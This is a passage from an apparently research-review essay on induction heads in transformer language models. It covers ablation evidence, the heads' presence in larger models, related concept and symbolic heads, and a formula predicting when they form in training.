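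The researchers also tested whether removing a head undoes what the model learned during the phase change. For each of the 10,000 tokens, they measured the change in loss from the start to the end of the phase change, then scaled the vector of these changes to unit length. They took the dot product of this vector with the vector of loss changes caused by removing the head.

Suppose there were only three tokens, and the phase change lowered the loss on "leys" by 2, raised it on "Potter" by 1 and left the third unchanged. These changes, scaled to a vector of length 1, are (−0.89, 0.45, 0). If ablating a head raises the loss on "leys" by 1.6 and lowers it on "Potter" by 0.8, the dot product of the scaled vector with the ablation's changes, (1.6, −0.8, 0), is about −1.8. A negative value means the ablation partly reverses the phase change, and induction heads had negative values.

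These results are easiest to interpret in attention-only models. In them, apart from a final rescaling, the logits are the sum of the heads' contributions and a term that depends only on the current token. That term can't use earlier text, so all in-context learning must come through the heads. In models with MLP layers, in-context learning may depend on combinations of heads and MLP layers. Removing a head can disturb an MLP layer that didn't need that head's information, or an MLP layer that draws on two heads may still work well enough with one. Even without MLP layers, if two heads do similar work, removing them one at a time can understate the importance of each.

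The models with MLP layers also produced some unexplained results. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on in-context learning from removing the others. In the four-layer model, no heads stood out as clearly as in the other models. Olsson and colleagues rate the ablations as strong, causal evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning in attention-only models, and as medium evidence for the same claim in small models with MLP layers.

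"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no such ablations for its full-scale models. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the parameter count, and the compute needed to test one head grows in proportion to the parameter count. Testing every head in a model with 1,000 times as many parameters therefore takes about 10,000 times as much compute, and the tests would have had to be repeated at every checkpoint. Other researchers have since ablated heads in larger models.

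### Heads that translate and match patterns

For large models, Olsson and colleagues instead examined what individual heads do. They present three heads from the 13-billion-parameter model. All three pass the test on repeated random tokens, so they are induction heads by the paper's definition:

| What the head does on ordinary or constructed text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
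| Copies literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translates | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches patterns | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copier repeats names and phrases such as "a small son", and whole sentences when a passage occurs twice.

The researchers tested the translation head on the same sentence in English, French and German. At each word of a translation, it attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. Its attention jumped back and forth because word order differs between the languages. The head didn't always raise the logit of the right word directly. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further, which would also fit its low copying score.

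For the third head, Olah made up a classification task. Each line has two words and a label: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. To predict a label, the head should look back at the label of an earlier line of the same type. After "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to the line "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though that line also contains "bird". On a range of similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to correct positions, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

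This task is close to few-shot learning, and it makes the broader hypothesis more believable. The same head that matches identical tokens in random text can match lines by type. Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations. The head may run a general procedure that finds something similar and continues in the same way, with literal copying as the special case where the two are identical. Or it may copy literally when it works with plain token embeddings and match by meaning when earlier layers supply more abstract representations, such as ones that place an English word near its French equivalent.

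"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" could not reverse-engineer these heads. It chose them as illustrations, so the results don't indicate how common such heads are. Observing where a head attends doesn't show how much worse the model would do without it. The paper rates this argument as showing only that a large role for induction heads is plausible.

The argument from the mechanism is more secure, but it supports a weaker claim. An induction head looks for similar cases in the context and copies what came next. This is a nearest-neighbour method, and such methods improve with more cases, so the head should help more with later tokens, which have more context before them. Induction heads must therefore contribute something to in-context learning in any model that has them. The argument supports a stronger claim in a two-layer attention-only model, because the only obvious alternative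 explanation is simple copying heads, and one-layer models have those without showing the gain in in-context learning. In a 40-layer model with MLP layers, no one can list all the alternatives.

### The step to large models

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for two claims: that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. For small attention-only models, they rate the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, they rate it as strong and causal for "some", and medium and causal for "most". For large models, they rate it as medium for both claims, with correlational and mechanistic support for "some" and only correlational support for "most".

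The case that induction heads provide *most* in-context learning in large models depends almost entirely on timing. Of the six arguments, the researchers give a medium grade only to the heads and the gain in in-context learning appearing together, and the full-scale models have few checkpoints at which to observe this. They rate the smeared keys as weak evidence, the heads that translate and match patterns as a matter of plausibility, and the resemblance to small models as an analogy. They give no grade to ablation or to the known mechanism as evidence for this claim.

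The case for large models therefore relies heavily on analogy with small ones. Every model with more than one layer goes through the phase change and forms induction heads. The token-loss difference is roughly the same across these models, both before the change and after it, and the plots of their per-token losses have similar shapes. The researchers ask at what size models would start to work differently, and why none of the measurements would show it.

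The measurements may not be able to detect mechanisms other than induction heads. The prefix-matching score detects induction heads, so a head with some other important function would get a low score. The token-loss difference combines the effects of all mechanisms without separating them. The per-token losses are more promising, since a new mechanism should help with different tokens, but a plot of two directions out of 10,000 leaves out a great deal.

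The position of induction heads does change with model size. In the small attention-only models, they form in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most are in the first half of the network, so in the 40-layer model at least 20 further layers can build on the output of such a head. This may allow large models to use the same kind of head for more abstract tasks, but it also means that the head could have a quite different role from its counterpart in a small model.

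The alternative that Olsson and colleagues find most compelling is that other kinds of composition also contribute to the gain. An induction head is one example of a later head using an earlier head's output to decide where to attend. A two-layer model with 24 heads has little room for other examples, but the 13-billion-parameter model has 1,600 heads and could contain many. If all these heads form during the phase change, the ones that don't perform induction could together account for more of the gain than the ones that do, and every curve in the paper could still look the same.

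The smeared-key experiment doesn't resolve this objection. It shows that one layer can produce the gain without composition between heads, but the objection is about mechanisms that only a larger model has the capacity for. Testing the objection would require ablating the induction heads in a large model and measuring what remains.

Olsson and colleagues also discuss other groups' results that seem to conflict with their hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas found that keeping the order of words in the context matters, as expected if models rely on induction. But in some of their experiments, deleting everything except the nouns lowered the loss. This happened only when they retrained models on the altered text, and the differences were small enough that variation between training runs might explain them. Xie and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older kind of network, did better than transformers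 on artificial data designed to test a theory of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the structure of that data suits LSTMs. Neither result is strong evidence about large transformers trained on ordinary text.

### Why a constant 0.4 nats need not mean a constant mechanism

The agreement on 0.4 nats across model sizes seems at first to be the best evidence of continuity. Olsson and colleagues checked whether it depended on comparing tokens 50 and 500 by also comparing the full-scale models' loss at the last token in the context (token 8,192) with their loss at various earlier positions. The improvement still varied only slightly with model size.

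Large models predict better than small ones at every position. They gain their whole advantage very early in a text, most of it within the first ten tokens, and after that their loss falls by about as much as a small model's. The researchers suggest that large models' greater knowledge of the world may be part of the reason, since a model that knows more has less to learn from the text.

The token-loss difference therefore misses the part of the context where size matters most. If large models are better at drawing conclusions from a few words, most of that benefit comes before token 50, and subtracting the two losses removes it.

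Equal totals can also have different sources. Imagine a small model whose 0.4 nats come entirely from copying. A larger model already predicts some of the repeated names and phrases from general knowledge, so copying lowers its loss by only 0.25 nats. If it also follows the argument of the text well enough to gain another 0.15, its total is again 0.4. Olsson and colleagues argue more generally that a large model has already made the easy gains by token 50, so a further 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve and may require additional mechanisms. The same reasoning applies within a single training run, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling after the phase change.

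There is a hint of this in one of the small models, the six-layer attention-only model. In the second half of training, it develops a head that is *not* an induction head, yet ablating that head has an effect much like undoing the phase change. The researchers don't know what the head does, and they can't explain why greater ability and greater difficulty should balance so closely at every size. They say their account makes the constant figure "strange" rather than "shocking".

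### What the researchers predicted and what they explained afterwards

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah first noticed the bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He then had the idea of checking which tokens' losses changed most there, and made the connection to in-context learning. This account suggests that nobody predicted from the small models what the large ones would do and then confirmed it, which would have been the most impressive way to carry the mechanism over.

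Olah described the work in a Stanford talk, *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, when he expected publication to be at least a month or two away. He introduced the sudden improvement as a mystery that he and his colleagues wanted to understand, and said that it occurred across model sizes. He then turned to the smallest models. One-layer attention-only transformers don't go through the change and two-layer ones do, so comparing them might reveal the cause. This order matches the statement of contributions, though a talk needn't follow the order in which the research happened. The researchers had seen the phase change in models of various sizes before they published an explanation, and they used the small models to explain it.

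Elhage and colleagues announced a follow-up on larger models in 2021, only 11 weeks before it appeared. The announcement therefore seems to be a preview of results they already had, and it doesn't change this account.

The smeared-key result has a much better claim to be a prediction. The mechanism implies that a one-layer model can't form induction heads because it lacks information about the previous token, and that supplying this information should produce the phase change. The earlier curves didn't guarantee this result, and the researchers describe what they might have seen if induction heads had been only one of several major causes. They didn't register the prediction publicly beforehand, so readers have to rely on their account of the reasoning. The prediction was also about the effect of altering a small model, so it tells us little about whether one can forecast the behavior of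 a larger one.

The test on repeated random tokens comes closest to a real prediction about the large models. If the mechanism carries over, some heads should pass the test, and some did, though they might not have. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, soon ran the test on publicly available models and found likely induction heads in them too. The heads that translate and match patterns are weaker evidence that the theory could predict what large models contain. Viewing induction as a nearest-neighbour method gave a reason to look for such heads, but Olah selected the examples himself.

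Neither Anthropic paper records a forecast of the size or date of the 13-billion-parameter model's gain. By Olsson and colleagues' measure, in-context learning did not improve gradually during training and was not greater in larger models, although they write that one would naively expect both.

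## Where induction heads have been found since, and whether the circuit is the same

The largest model in the 2022 study had 13 billion parameters. Other researchers have since looked for induction heads in larger models and in models from other developers, and a few have examined how those heads work.

Whether a large model has the same mechanism as a two-layer one depends on the level of description. The two may share only a behaviour, such as continuing a repeated random sequence. They may share an algorithm, finding the current token's earlier occurrence and copying what followed. They may also share a circuit, with the same kinds of head carrying out the same steps. Within a single training run, one can also ask whether the individual heads that carry out these steps early on still do so at the end.

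### The models with published scores

In 2022 Tom Lieberum checked public models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families for induction heads. Late that year, in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model Meta built as an open replica of GPT-3, on prefix matching and copying. A small set of heads had non-trivial scores on both.

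The largest model with published scores appears to be Llama3-70B. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) calculated a prefix-matching score for each of its heads, using 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. They used these scores as a comparison for another kind of head. They gave no copying scores, so the evidence for induction heads is weaker in Llama3-70B than in OPT-66B.

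Induction heads have also been found in many smaller models. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, found them in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and reproduced their results in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy single tokens in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found induction heads in smaller Pythia models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

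The heads also appear when the input isn't written text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) measured prefix matching in SpiritLM, a speech and text model whose text-only backbone is Llama-2-7B. Prefix-matching heads had a similar distribution for all three input types tested, although the strength of their scores varied.

None of these studies reports a model without induction heads, so the claim that they exist is by far the safest of the three. However, the models are all transformers. Mamba replaces attention with a running summary of the text, so it has no attention weights from which to calculate a prefix-matching score. A Mamba model could learn to continue a repeated sequence without containing anything that fits the definition of an induction head.

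### How many heads

Xu tried to find out how many heads a model needs for induction. The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair, AB, among filler tokens and ended with a second A. Xu compared each head's attention to B with its average attention to the other positions, and kept the heads where the ratio was at least 50.

The meaning of this threshold isn't entirely clear. By the published formula, the ratio could never exceed 255 in a sequence of 256 tokens, but Xu reports ratios of up to 681 for induction and far higher ones for previous-token heads. The calculation probably used the head's measured attention to other positions instead of a fixed baseline. If it counted all the other positions, a ratio of 50 means B receives roughly a sixth of the head's attention.

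Studies of Meta's 8-billion-parameter models used other criteria for induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rank in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying.

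| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124 million parameters | 144 | 3–6 | attention ratio, several thresholds |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | attention ratio of at least 50 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | attention ratio of at least 50 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | attention ratio of at least 50 |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | attention ratio of at least 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | about 30 | prefix matching of at least 0.3 |
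| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 7 | top 5% on both scores |

The two Llama models have the same layout, so most of the gap between 30 and 7 probably comes from the criteria. A ranking rule would also usually find a few "induction heads" in a model that had none. The top 5% of 1,024 heads is about 51 heads, and two unrelated lists of 51 would share two or three by chance, which is fewer than the seven found.

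Researchers also disagree on whether the copying score is needed. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* uses only the prefix-matching score, on the grounds that a high one is specific to induction heads, while many less relevant heads copy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces model components to the training examples that promote them, found that a measure of prefix matching alone was worse at picking out useful examples than one that also covered the head's output.

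Xu also tested the effect of removing the heads. In OLMo 1B, removing the two most selective heads cut accuracy on the test sequences from 1.00% to 0.05%, and removing more made no further difference. In OLMoE, this took four heads. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads in the table cut accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, but it reached zero only when all 11 heads with a ratio of at least 10 were removed. The circuit is therefore spread over different numbers of heads in different models, and "three heads" is a fair description of OLMo 1B but leaves out part of the circuit in Pythia 1B.

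The accuracies are very low to begin with. One per cent of 2,000 sequences is 20 correct answers, and 0.05% is one. In one control, removing random heads from the same layers raised Pythia 1B's accuracy from about 4% to 36%, and Xu could not trace the increase to particular heads.

A test on ordinary web text is more reassuring. At positions where the next token had appeared earlier, removing OLMoE's four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. The finding that induction takes 3 to 11 heads still comes from one author's preprints and one type of screen, and covers only models with at most 1 billion active parameters.

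### Two routes to the same attention pattern

A high prefix-matching score doesn't show how a head finds the right token. The two-layer models used K-composition with a previous-token head, but Olsson and colleagues reported another mechanism, called pointer arithmetic, in GPT-2.

*What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* divides K-composition into five steps, and pointer arithmetic fits the same outline. For the sequence K T M K, the two routes work like this:

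| Step | K-composition | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| An early head attends | from T to the K before it | from the last K to the first K |
| It copies | the identity of that token, K, into T's position | the position of that token, 1, into the last K's position |
| The later head reads | its query from the current token and its keys from the early head's records | its query from the copied position and its keys from each token's own position |
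| It matches | the current K with the record of K at T | "one after position 1" with position 2 |
| It copies | T | T |

Pointer arithmetic is a form of Q-composition, because the early head's output feeds the query. A head can get a perfect prefix-matching score using either pointer arithmetic or K-composition. Ablation can distinguish the two, because K-composition depends on a previous-token head, whereas pointer arithmetic depends on a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier copy of the current token.

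Pointer arithmetic also requires a position that a head can copy. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the residual stream contains it from the start. Pythia, Llama, OLMo and Qwen models instead rotate the queries and keys inside each head by an angle that depends on position. Their residual streams start without a position vector, which makes pointer arithmetic less likely in these models but doesn't rule it out.

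There is some evidence for K-composition in the larger models. When Xu removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads, accuracy on the induction test fell to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. But the control figures, from removing random heads, are identical to the control figures for removing the induction heads. Controls matched to a larger set of heads in different layers should have given different numbers, so the comparison with random heads is weak evidence here. The same control figures show accuracy in OLMoE falling to 1.30% when random heads were removed.

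Xu reports that removing any one of three previous-token heads from the GPT-2-style model lowered its accuracy by at most one percentage point from 16.1%, while removing a single induction head lowered it by 5 to 10 points. The smaller drop might mean that the model uses pointer arithmetic, or simply that its other previous-token heads can do the same job.

Saanum and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Qwen2.5-1.5B when they removed a previous-token head in one layer and examined an induction head in the next. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which it should not have done if the two heads formed the textbook circuit with no backup. But when there were several such tokens, it almost completely lost the ability to select the right one. The removed head apparently supplied information about the wider context,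 while the basic match came from elsewhere.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tested a duplicate-token head in OLMoE that never passed the induction screen during training. Removing it lowered induction accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Xu treats detecting duplicates as a normal step of the induction circuit, but the two-layer circuit has no such step. The head might be part of something like pointer arithmetic, or it might just improve the induction heads' queries, as Redwood's researchers found for similar heads in their two-layer model. Xu's ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

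### Heads that use more of the context

An induction head that matches only the current token is of limited use in ordinary text, where many words can be followed by several different words. If a letter mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the next "San" matches both earlier uses of the word.

Saanum and colleagues tested how models handle tokens with more than one possible successor. They built sequences from chunks such as *a b c*, *b c a* and *c b a*, with random tokens in place of the letters. Here *c* leads to *a* in one chunk and to *b* in another, so the model has to identify which chunk it is in. In every model, some induction heads in later layers learned over the course of the sequence to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk. Induction heads in earlier layers did not improve, and they spread their attention over the possible successors.

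The pattern also held in English. When a prompt about the two cities pointed to San Antonio, an adaptive head in Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio", while a static head split its attention about evenly between the two names.

When the researchers removed all the induction heads they had found, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the artificial sequences no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance, so it had some other way to do part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference in any of the models.

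Adaptive heads pass the standard test on repeated random tokens, and they still attend to the token after an earlier match and copy it, so they are fairly clear examples of the original algorithm with a better matching rule. Even the two-layer models had an early form of this rule, since their induction heads matched on more than one preceding token.

### Heads that copy whole words

Translation is harder to explain this way, because a word may have three tokens in one language and one in another. Feucht and colleagues found heads that seem to copy a word's meaning as a unit, which they call concept induction heads. For example, "windowpane" is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When the word is about to recur, a token-copying head attends to the first token, "window", while a concept induction head attends to the last, "ane", where models tend to store information about the whole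 word.

To find heads that carry whole words, the researchers used prompts in which a stretch of random tokens, followed by a word such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), appears once and then starts to repeat. They also made a version with different tokens in the first half, so that the model had nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, just before the repeated word, inserted it into the altered version, and checked whether "ax" became more probable after "w". A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more probable, so one that also makes "ax" more probable is probably carrying the whole word.

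They measured token copying similarly, using random tokens and the probability of the very next one. Within each model, the two scores were uncorrelated across heads, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers. Token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers, whereas most induction heads in the largest models of the 2022 study were in the first half of the network. This difference may partly reflect the methods, since the 2025 study ranked heads by their effect on the model's output and the 2022 study identified them by their attention.

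Concept heads and token-copying heads also do different jobs. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top concept heads in Llama-2-7B with their averages, the model got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but no worse at copying nonsense. Doing the same to the token-copying heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy a list of English words after either change, presumably because either kind of head can do it. Results were similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but the effects of removing token-copying heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

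With 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8B, asked to repeat a short Python loop, rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression.

Another experiment supports the idea that concept heads carry meanings. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. It then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child".

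### Heads that match abstract roles

Yang and colleagues studied a more abstract kind of pattern in Llama3-70B. Here is an example in the style of their task, with a caret as the separator:

*kite ^ mud ^ kite*
*sand ^ plum ^ sand*
*rope ^ jar ^*

The answer is "rope", because the third word in each line repeats the first. A literal induction head would match the last caret with the earlier ones and copy the words that followed them: "mud", "kite", "plum", "sand" and "jar". "Rope" isn't among them. The model still completed 95% of such problems correctly after two examples, even though the words were random.

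The researchers propose that it does this in three stages:

1. In early layers, heads at the last word of each example attend to the matching word and record its place in the line ("same as the first word"), with little information about the word itself.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the final separator to the last words of the earlier examples and predict that the same role comes next.
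3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that has this role in the current line and copy it.

To identify the heads in each stage, Yang and colleagues took the outputs of heads on one prompt and inserted them into another. In one test, the two prompts used the same words but followed different rules, so a head carrying the rule should change the answer in a predictable way. They also removed the highest-scoring heads of each type, which quickly brought the probability of the right answer down to zero. When they instead removed low-scoring heads from the same layers as a control, they had to remove almost all of them to reach zero.

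Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads themselves might perform such abstract matching. In Llama3-70B, the scores for symbolic induction correlated only weakly with prefix matching (r = 0.13), but strongly (r = 0.82) with a measure for function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples show. The weak correlation makes it unlikely that ordinary induction heads perform most symbolic induction. Because it was measured over thousands of heads, it doesn't rule out a few that do both, like the pattern-matching head in the 13-billion-parameter model.

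### A generalised mechanism or a different one

The best argument for a single mechanism comes from how heads change during training. Some of OLMo-2-7B's top concept heads had high token-copying scores at earlier checkpoints, so they may have copied tokens before they copied words. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Feucht and colleagues also found a few heads in Llama-2-7B that attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and suggest that these heads may copy the next "thing", whatever its size.

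Evidence from trained models, however, mostly suggests that the circuits differ, since different heads do the abstract work and removing them damages different abilities. Concept heads don't satisfy the 2022 definition when a word has several tokens, because they attend to the word's last token rather than the token that comes next. Symbolic induction heads output a role that other heads must still turn into a word. Yang and colleagues use "induction" for any prediction based on which items have followed which in the context. That definition is too broad for the name "induction head" to specify much about how these heads work.

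These heads seem best described as relatives of induction heads, since they share the general method of looking back for a similar case and using what came next. The experiments on concept heads show what they attend to and what they copy, but not how they find the end of the right word, so it is unknown whether they rely on anything like a previous-token head.

### Turnover during training

Even ordinary induction heads may change over a training run. Xu applied the screen for induction heads to checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and compared the first heads to pass with those that passed at the end of training.

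The Jaccard index measures overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no heads in common. It was 0.33 for both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 for OLMoE. With other screening thresholds, the values ranged from 0.2 to 0.5.

These similar overlap values come from different changes during training. In OLMo 1B no head dropped out, so an overlap of one third with a final set of three means that there was one early head and two more were added. In Pythia 1B the published details fit five early heads, of which three faded and two remained, plus one that appeared later, so two of six heads are shared. OLMoE seems to have kept two of its five early heads and added two, which gives two out of seven. With sets this small, counting or excluding a single head near the threshold changes the index a lot.

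Some of the changes were large, however. The attention ratios of OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. The ratio for one of its final induction heads rose from 25 to 165.

Xu then removed the heads that had faded, to see whether they still contributed. In Pythia 1B, removing three of them lowered induction accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint but did not lower it at the end. By then they had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. In OLMoE, removing the faded heads lowered accuracy by 10.3 points early on and still lowered it by 4.0 at the end. One of them had become an attention sink, and removing it alone no longer lowered accuracy. Another had become a duplicate-token head, and removing it alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

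A head can therefore stop looking like an induction head and still be needed for induction. But each model was trained once, only OLMoE had heads that became duplicate-token heads, and final accuracy was only about 4 to 5%.

The set of heads can also be stable. The GPT-2-style model's training data changed from one collection of web text to another after the model was already well trained. Xu found the same five induction heads before and after the change, an overlap of 1.00. However, the second phase lasted only about 0.5 billion tokens, and the two collections were similar.

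Separate training runs can differ as well. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters six times from different random starting points, on simple stories with the added task of remembering a code word and repeating it when asked. Xu measured how much each head's output varied and found that a different group of heads stood out in each run. In one run they were all in the first layer, and in another they were in the last two. These two models still overlapped, because the second also did much worse without the four first-layer heads that the first used. The task also isn't a pure test of induction. The code words came from a fixed list of 512, so a first-layer head could learn to recognise them without any record of the preceding token.

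In larger models, heads may also compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared changes in induction scores in two Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads' scores fell considerably while others rose.

Someone who knew only the two-layer models in 2021 could thus have predicted that much larger transformers would continue repeated random sequences, and that some of their heads would attend to the right token and copy it. The two-layer models are a less reliable guide to the circuit in larger models. Previous-token heads seem to matter in models with around 1 billion parameters, but GPT-2 has another route to induction, OLMoE depends on a type of head that the original circuit lacks, and no one has traced the circuit in models the size of OPT-66B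 or Llama3-70B. The small models give no way to predict which individual heads will perform induction in a larger model, and an early checkpoint of the larger model only partly predicts them.

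## When induction heads form, and why model size matters little

Induction heads reportedly form in the same short, early window of training in models of every size. A survey by Barez and colleagues still gives the 2022 figure for that window, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Later experiments support the claim that model size matters little, but they don't support a fixed number of tokens.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) ran the most direct test in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained transformers with many different settings, recorded when induction heads appeared, and looked for a formula that could predict this before training starts.

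### A formula without model size

Batch size and context size affect when induction heads form. Batch size is the number of text sequences a model processes before each parameter update, and context size is the number of tokens in each sequence. A batch of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each comes to 16,384 tokens per update.

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. For the smallest model, which has two layers of eight heads, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 and the context size from 4 to 2,048, one at a time. They used seven settings for each of the two larger sizes. They then added six public Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048. No induction heads formed in three of the settings, which left 35 models.

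For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over the course of training and fitted three straight segments to the curve: a flat stretch, a steep rise and a plateau. They dated emergence to the point where the first two segments meet, which is the start of the rise.

They then tested how well batch size, context size and model size predict the number of updates before that date. Model size was the only one of the three without a significant effect (p = .966). Leaving it out gives

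U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

where U is the number of updates, B the batch size and C the context size. Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed before induction heads form by 23% but increases the number of tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. The heads therefore don't form after a fixed number of updates or tokens. An update with more tokens contributes more to their formation, but the increase is less than proportional.

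A non-significant result can mean that the data are too noisy to show an effect, so the size of the uncertainty matters. The researchers estimated that the number of updates varies with model size to the power −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. The largest model has about 140 times as many parameters as the smallest. Across that range, the best estimate implies about 1% fewer updates, and the interval runs from roughly half as many to a little under twice as many. A modest effect of size is still possible, but a tenfold one is very unlikely if the relationship is a power law.

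### How well the formula predicts

Predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlate at r = .986. This overstates how accurate the predictions are, because both numbers are the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, which is known in advance. Tokens per update vary about 4,000-fold across the models, so even a rule that gave every model the same number of updates would produce a high correlation.

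Predicting the number of updates is harder. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula five times, each time leaving out seven of the 35 models and then predicting the number of updates for those seven. The formula accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of updates, which is a good result for a formula with two settings and a constant.

They also repeated six settings with three random starting points each. The next table compares the averages with the formula's predictions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

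| Batch size | Context size | Observed updates | Updates by the formula | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 6,610 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 1,820 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

Changing the settings alone shifts when induction heads form by a factor of about 20, measured in tokens. The formula predicts this variation to within a factor of about 1.6, but it tends to overestimate the benefit of bigger updates. Increasing the context from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the number of updates by only 11%, compared with a predicted 35%, and increasing the batch from 128 to 512 reduced it by 16%, compared with a predicted 40%. The benefit of bigger updates seems to run out, so the formula is risky to use beyond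 the settings it was fitted to.

The evidence on large models is also thinner than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives the range of sizes as more than three orders of magnitude, but 140-fold is only a little over two. Above 350 million parameters, size varies only among the Pythia models. These all have the same batch and context size, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. But Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then only every 1,000 updates, so the curves can't date the start of the rise very precisely, and a difference of a few hundred updates between two Pythia models could go unnoticed.

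The formula also didn't forecast the Pythia results, because the Pythia models were among the 35 used to fit it. Testing its ability to forecast would require fitting it only to the models of up to 350 million parameters, then checking it against the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones. Aoyama and colleagues don't report such a test, so their result describes a pattern across model sizes that someone could now use for forecasting.

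### Two worked cases

The formula gives the following for Pythia's settings (this calculation and the next are arithmetic from the published formula, not results in the paper):

N = 574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

At about 2.1 million tokens per update, that is roughly 390 updates. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which retrained small Pythia models with their original settings, instead places one emergence window at updates 1,400 to 1,500, or about 3 billion tokens. Much of this difference may come from the definitions, because the formula gives the start of the rise, while the window covers a period when the heads are already forming. But a gap of about a thousand updates is too large for the two figures to be used interchangeably.

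The small models of the 2022 study are a harder case. They processed roughly a million tokens per update with a context of 8,192, which implies a batch size of about 128:

N = 574,000 × 128^0.63 × 8,192^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 21.3 × 30.7 ≈ 0.37 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads form between 1 and 3 billion tokens into training. Differing definitions again explain some of the gap, since they chose their window from the stretch in which the token-loss difference rises fastest. Even so, their window begins after almost three times as many tokens as the formula gives.

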